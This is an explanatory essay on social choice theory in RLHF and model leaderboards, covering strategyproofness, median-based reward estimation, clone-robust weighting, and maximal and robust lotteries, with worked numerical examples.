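Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins. For every other such rule, there is some set of rankings at which a voter can gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how much the voter would need to know about the other votes.

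In 1977, Gibbard showed that allowing chance helps only a little. If a randomised rule is strategyproof and always picks a candidate whom every voter ranks first when there is one, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that voter's favourite. Every voter can have some influence, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only when its owner is drawn. In the example above, B would win 55% of the time and A 45%.

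The drawback of a random dictatorship is that it uses only voters' first choices. If ten voters have ten different favourites but all rank the same compromise a close second, the compromise never wins.

### What carries over to labellers and leaderboards

The theorem is relevant to RLHF when labellers care how the finished model behaves. Asking them to compare only two responses at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because their combined answers decide among many possible responses. A labeller who cares only about being paid may be careless but has no reason to manipulate the result.

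An arena also chooses its first-place model from more than two candidates, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model with another fixed formula can't make the choice strategyproof, even if every user votes on every pair. Real users see only a few pairs, which makes manipulation harder to plan, but the simulations of strategic voting described earlier show that it is still possible. A random dictatorship, which would publish one random user's favourite, would remove the incentive to lie, but the resulting leaderboard would be of little use.

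Strategyproofness also protects only against people misreporting their own preferences. It doesn't stop somebody from voting through several accounts or supplying poisoned data, or a developer from entering copies of a model or training on a benchmark's tasks.

### How one labeller can steer the policy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who want the final policy to match their own preferences. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The researchers examine an existing algorithm that estimates each labeller's weights separately and then searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

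In one of their examples, response P scores 0.5 on each of two features, while response Q scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. If both are honest, P wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75 for Q. But if labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported reward for P drops to 0, and Q wins with 0.75 against 0.5 for P. Labeller 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

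One labeller can do far more damage by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Suppose nine labellers together get a reward of almost 1 from P, and the tenth gets nothing. Q gives the tenth a reward of 0.01 and the others nothing, but it scores highly on the third feature, which is irrelevant to them all. If the tenth labeller claims to value that feature strongly enough, Q wins and the total reward falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as the rewards allow.

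They also prove that preventing all such manipulation has a price. With k labellers, any strategyproof RLHF algorithm has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. If the best average is 1, the loss is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

The proof treats each possible response as a candidate and uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that a strategyproof algorithm must follow one labeller's preferences. Suppose there are ten labellers, and that labeller's favourite response gives them a reward of 1 and everybody else almost nothing, while another response would give everybody else almost 1. The average reward is then about 0.1 when it could have been about 0.9. The gap widens towards the full bound in the compromise example above, where each labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while the compromise is worth almost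 1 to all ten. A random dictatorship then averages about 0.1, compared with almost 1 for the compromise. More data wouldn't help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating preferences.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

A worst-case result doesn't rule out better rules in more restricted settings. Suppose five people report how formal a chatbot should be, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the person who wants 5 reports 15 instead, the mean rises to 5, which is what they wanted, but the median stays at 3. Any report of 3 or more would leave the median at 3, and a lower one would move it further from 5, so that person can't gain by lying.

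The median is strategyproof here because everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, which rules out many of the rankings that the theorem allows. But it doesn't protect against extra accounts. Two more reports of 5 would move the median to 4, and four more would move it to 5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to reward weights in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeller's choices.

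1. The algorithm fits a Bradley-Terry model to each labeller's comparisons to estimate that labeller's weights.
2. It draws a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it considers every median weight that is possible within those margins.
4. It chooses the policy whose reward is highest in the worst of these cases.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently. The best policy for a given set of weights then raises each feature with a positive weight, and lowers each feature with a negative weight, as far as possible. With an odd number of labellers, the median weight has the sign that most of them reported, so a majority vote between two options settles each feature.

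If the algorithm knew everybody's reported weights exactly, it would be fully strategyproof. In practice it must estimate them from noisy choices. A labeller with a weak preference chooses almost at random, so the estimate could have the wrong sign, and pretending to feel strongly makes this less likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

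Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. κ is larger when those comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the algorithm could choose. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

If everybody is honest, the loss in average reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

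where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term roughly constant, a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm approaches the best policy as both numbers grow. This requires the median weight to approach the mean. Their proof treats this as true in general, but it is true only if preferences are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4. The mean is −1, so lowering the feature would improve average welfare, but the median is 1, so the algorithm raises it. Recruiting more labellers from the same population would not change this.

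### When ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof in the limit where labellers always choose the response they prefer. This appears to contradict the claim that existing RLHF methods can be manipulated.

Ordinary RLHF pools everybody's labels and fits one model to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses to each prompt, with probabilities set by its learned rewards. They show that, on average, it affects each person's welfare in the same way as a lottery that picks a random labeller for each prompt and copies that labeller's choice. If 60 of 100 labellers choose response P and 40 choose Q, the lottery returns P 60% of the time. A labeller who prefers P makes it less likely by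 voting for Q, and cannot vote more strongly for P.

Exaggeration does help when labels are noisy. Suppose one of ten labellers scores P only 0.41 higher than Q. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that labeller would choose P 60% of the time if honest. If they always choose P instead, the lottery's chance of returning P rises by 4 percentage points. This gain disappears as honest choices become more consistent.

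The two papers are compatible because they study different algorithms and different kinds of label. The algorithms that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulated use the estimated strength of each labeller's preferences, which a labeller can exaggerate. Labels from people who always choose their favourite contain no information about strength, so the limiting form of RLHF can also produce low average welfare. If nine labellers prefer P by 0.1 each and the tenth prefers Q by 5, Q has the higher total reward by 4.1, but the lottery returns P 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain over random choice.

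Their strategyproof rules go beyond random dictatorship because this model restricts rewards to weighted sums of fixed features, whereas Gibbard's 1977 result lets voters have any preferences over the outcomes. For example, a developer could decide each prompt by majority vote, which is similar to the median algorithm's majority vote on each feature.

The result also requires that training prompts have the same distribution as prompts in use, and that the model sample its responses from its learned probabilities. The guarantee does not hold for a system that always returns the highest-scoring response.

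The worst case may be rare. The researchers fitted preferences to real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The strategyproof lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language model responses would have been better off with random choices. This was true under RLHF, the lottery and even the policy with the highest average welfare.

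### Making copied responses harmless

Even if all labels are honest, adding near-copies of a response can change what a reward model learns. Suppose people prefer response X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time, and Y to Z 70% of the time. X has the highest average win rate, at 57.5% against 55% for Y. Adding a near-copy of Z changes the averages to 56.7% for X and 60% for Y, so Y moves ahead. If every pair is compared equally often, standard RLHF ranks responses in order of average win rate (the Borda count), so it would also put Y first.

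*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a property that rules this out. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response has as small an effect as we like, provided the copy is similar enough to the original. Formally, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no original response's learned reward by more than δ, and the copy's reward is within δ of the original's. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, because new votes that correct an inaccurate dataset should be allowed to change the rewards.

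Standard RLHF fails this test because the copy counts as another full opponent, however little it adds. Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply each comparison's penalty in training by the weights of both responses. In the example above, if Z and its copy split Z's original weight, X stays ahead. By contrast, harmonic reweighting only reduces the effect of copies.

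The researchers illustrate the weights with points in a square. Three points at the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a fourth point close to one of the two corner points weighted 0.375. Together, this pair has a weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. But the new point is nearer the middle of the square, so its weight is 0.395 and the original's is only 0.025. This is harmless if people judge the two alike. If an attacker had falsified the votes on the copy, though, those votes would count for much more than the honest ones on the original, and the guarantee would not apply because the data would no longer match the population.

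In a case study, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to imitate three kinds of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the dataset changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted method. The researchers chose this example to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in real datasets.

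Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas real datasets often compare each response only once. The method also depends on a good measure of distance. An attacker might be able to reword a response so that the measure treats it as new while readers see the same content.

### Choosing with a maximal lottery

Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without measuring similarity. They start from the majority margin between each pair of candidates, which is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. If 55% prefer B to A and 45% prefer A to B, B's margin over A is 0.1.

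Imagine a game in which two players each name a candidate at the same time. The first player wins the margin of their candidate over the other player's, and the second player loses the same amount. This makes it a zero-sum game. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the other player does. If p gives the lottery's probabilities, q those of any alternative, and M the margins, then

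$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,M_{ij}\,q_j \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Such a lottery always exists, and standard optimisation software can find it efficiently.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin m. Let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities. For the lottery not to lose on average to any single candidate, we need

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}&\quad m(c-b)\ge 0\\
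\text{against B:}&\quad m(a-c)\ge 0\\
\text{against C:}&\quad m(b-a)\ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

Together these require c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so all three probabilities must be equal to 1/3.

In the example with 100 voters, B beats both A and C by 0.1. The lottery's average margin against B is −0.1a − 0.1c, which is negative unless a and c are both zero, so B wins with certainty. Without C, B still wins with certainty because it beats A by 0.1, and adding more copies of C wouldn't change the result either. If there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other one head to head, a maximal lottery always picks it. Adding an exact copy of a candidate can only divide that candidate's probability between the copies.

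Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that some existing methods already aim for this result by training a language model to produce responses that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. The researchers tested one such method against standard RLHF on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each experiment used 2,048 simulated votes on the best colour.

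| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red, with no third option | Blue | Blue |
| Same voters, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three-way cycle | Green | About a third each |

In the second row, 40% of voters ranked the colours red, green, blue and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF switched to red even though most voters put blue first. In the cycle, it settled almost entirely on green, though there was no more reason to choose it than red or blue.

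These experiments confirm that training can find the expected lottery when there are only three one-word answers, but they don't show that the method makes a better assistant. A real system also has to estimate how often people would prefer one response to another, and an optimiser can exploit errors in those estimates just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

### Where maximal lotteries fall short

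A leaderboard's readers may want a full ranking, but a maximal lottery gives only probabilities, often zero for most models. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) rank models in tiers by repeating the calculation. They put every model with a positive probability in the top tier, remove those models, and solve the game again for the rest. In the 100-voter example, this ranks the models B, A, C. In a three-way cycle, all three models share a tier.

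The probabilities can also change abruptly when two models are nearly tied. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with English and Spanish speakers, in which every margin within each group is 0.6. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2 and both to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others and gets a probability of 100%. If they cast 49%, the combined preferences form a cycle, and the probabilities become about 49.5% for model 1, 1% for model 2 and 49.5% for model 3. Under the repeated calculation, model 3 would rise from last place to a tie for first. Someone could promote model 3 just by sending more prompts in Spanish.

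In February 2026, Khalaf and colleagues proposed robust lotteries to reduce this sensitivity. A robust lottery maximises the worst average margin over a range of possible voter populations:

$$\max_p\;\min_{w}\;\min_q\;\sum_{i,j} p_i\,M_{ij}(w)\,q_j$$

Here w is the share of votes from each group, and M(w) gives the combined margins. The parameter ρ limits how far w can differ from the observed shares. At ρ = 0 the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 the lottery must allow for any mixture of the groups, including a single group on its own.

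In the two-language example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. Against any single model, the lottery wins at least 40% of the time in either language. Always picking model 1 would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Extra prompts in one language can't change this lottery unless they also change the margins within a language. It shares a drawback with giving each group of prompts equal weight, which is that a few false votes in a little-used language could matter.

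On LMArena data grouped by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version with ρ = 1 spread its probability over four models. On votes held back for testing, raising ρ from 0 to 1 improved the lowest win rate in any group but modestly reduced win rates in the groups where the lottery had done best. The gap between win rates on the training and test votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%.

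Under robust lotteries, a developer also can't gain by adding a copy of its model that does no better than the original against any opponent. But this result applies to the measured margins, so a developer could still benefit from the lottery-ticket effect described earlier.

Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof in general, so voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. This follows from Gibbard's 1977 result, because maximal lotteries always pick a Condorcet winner when there is one, and a random dictatorship may not. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. These rankings form a cycle, so each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If the first voter values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, their expected value is about 0.63. If they claim to prefer B to A, B beats both rivals and wins with certainty, and the first voter gets 0.9. To know that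 misreporting will help, the first voter has to know or correctly guess how the other two will vote.
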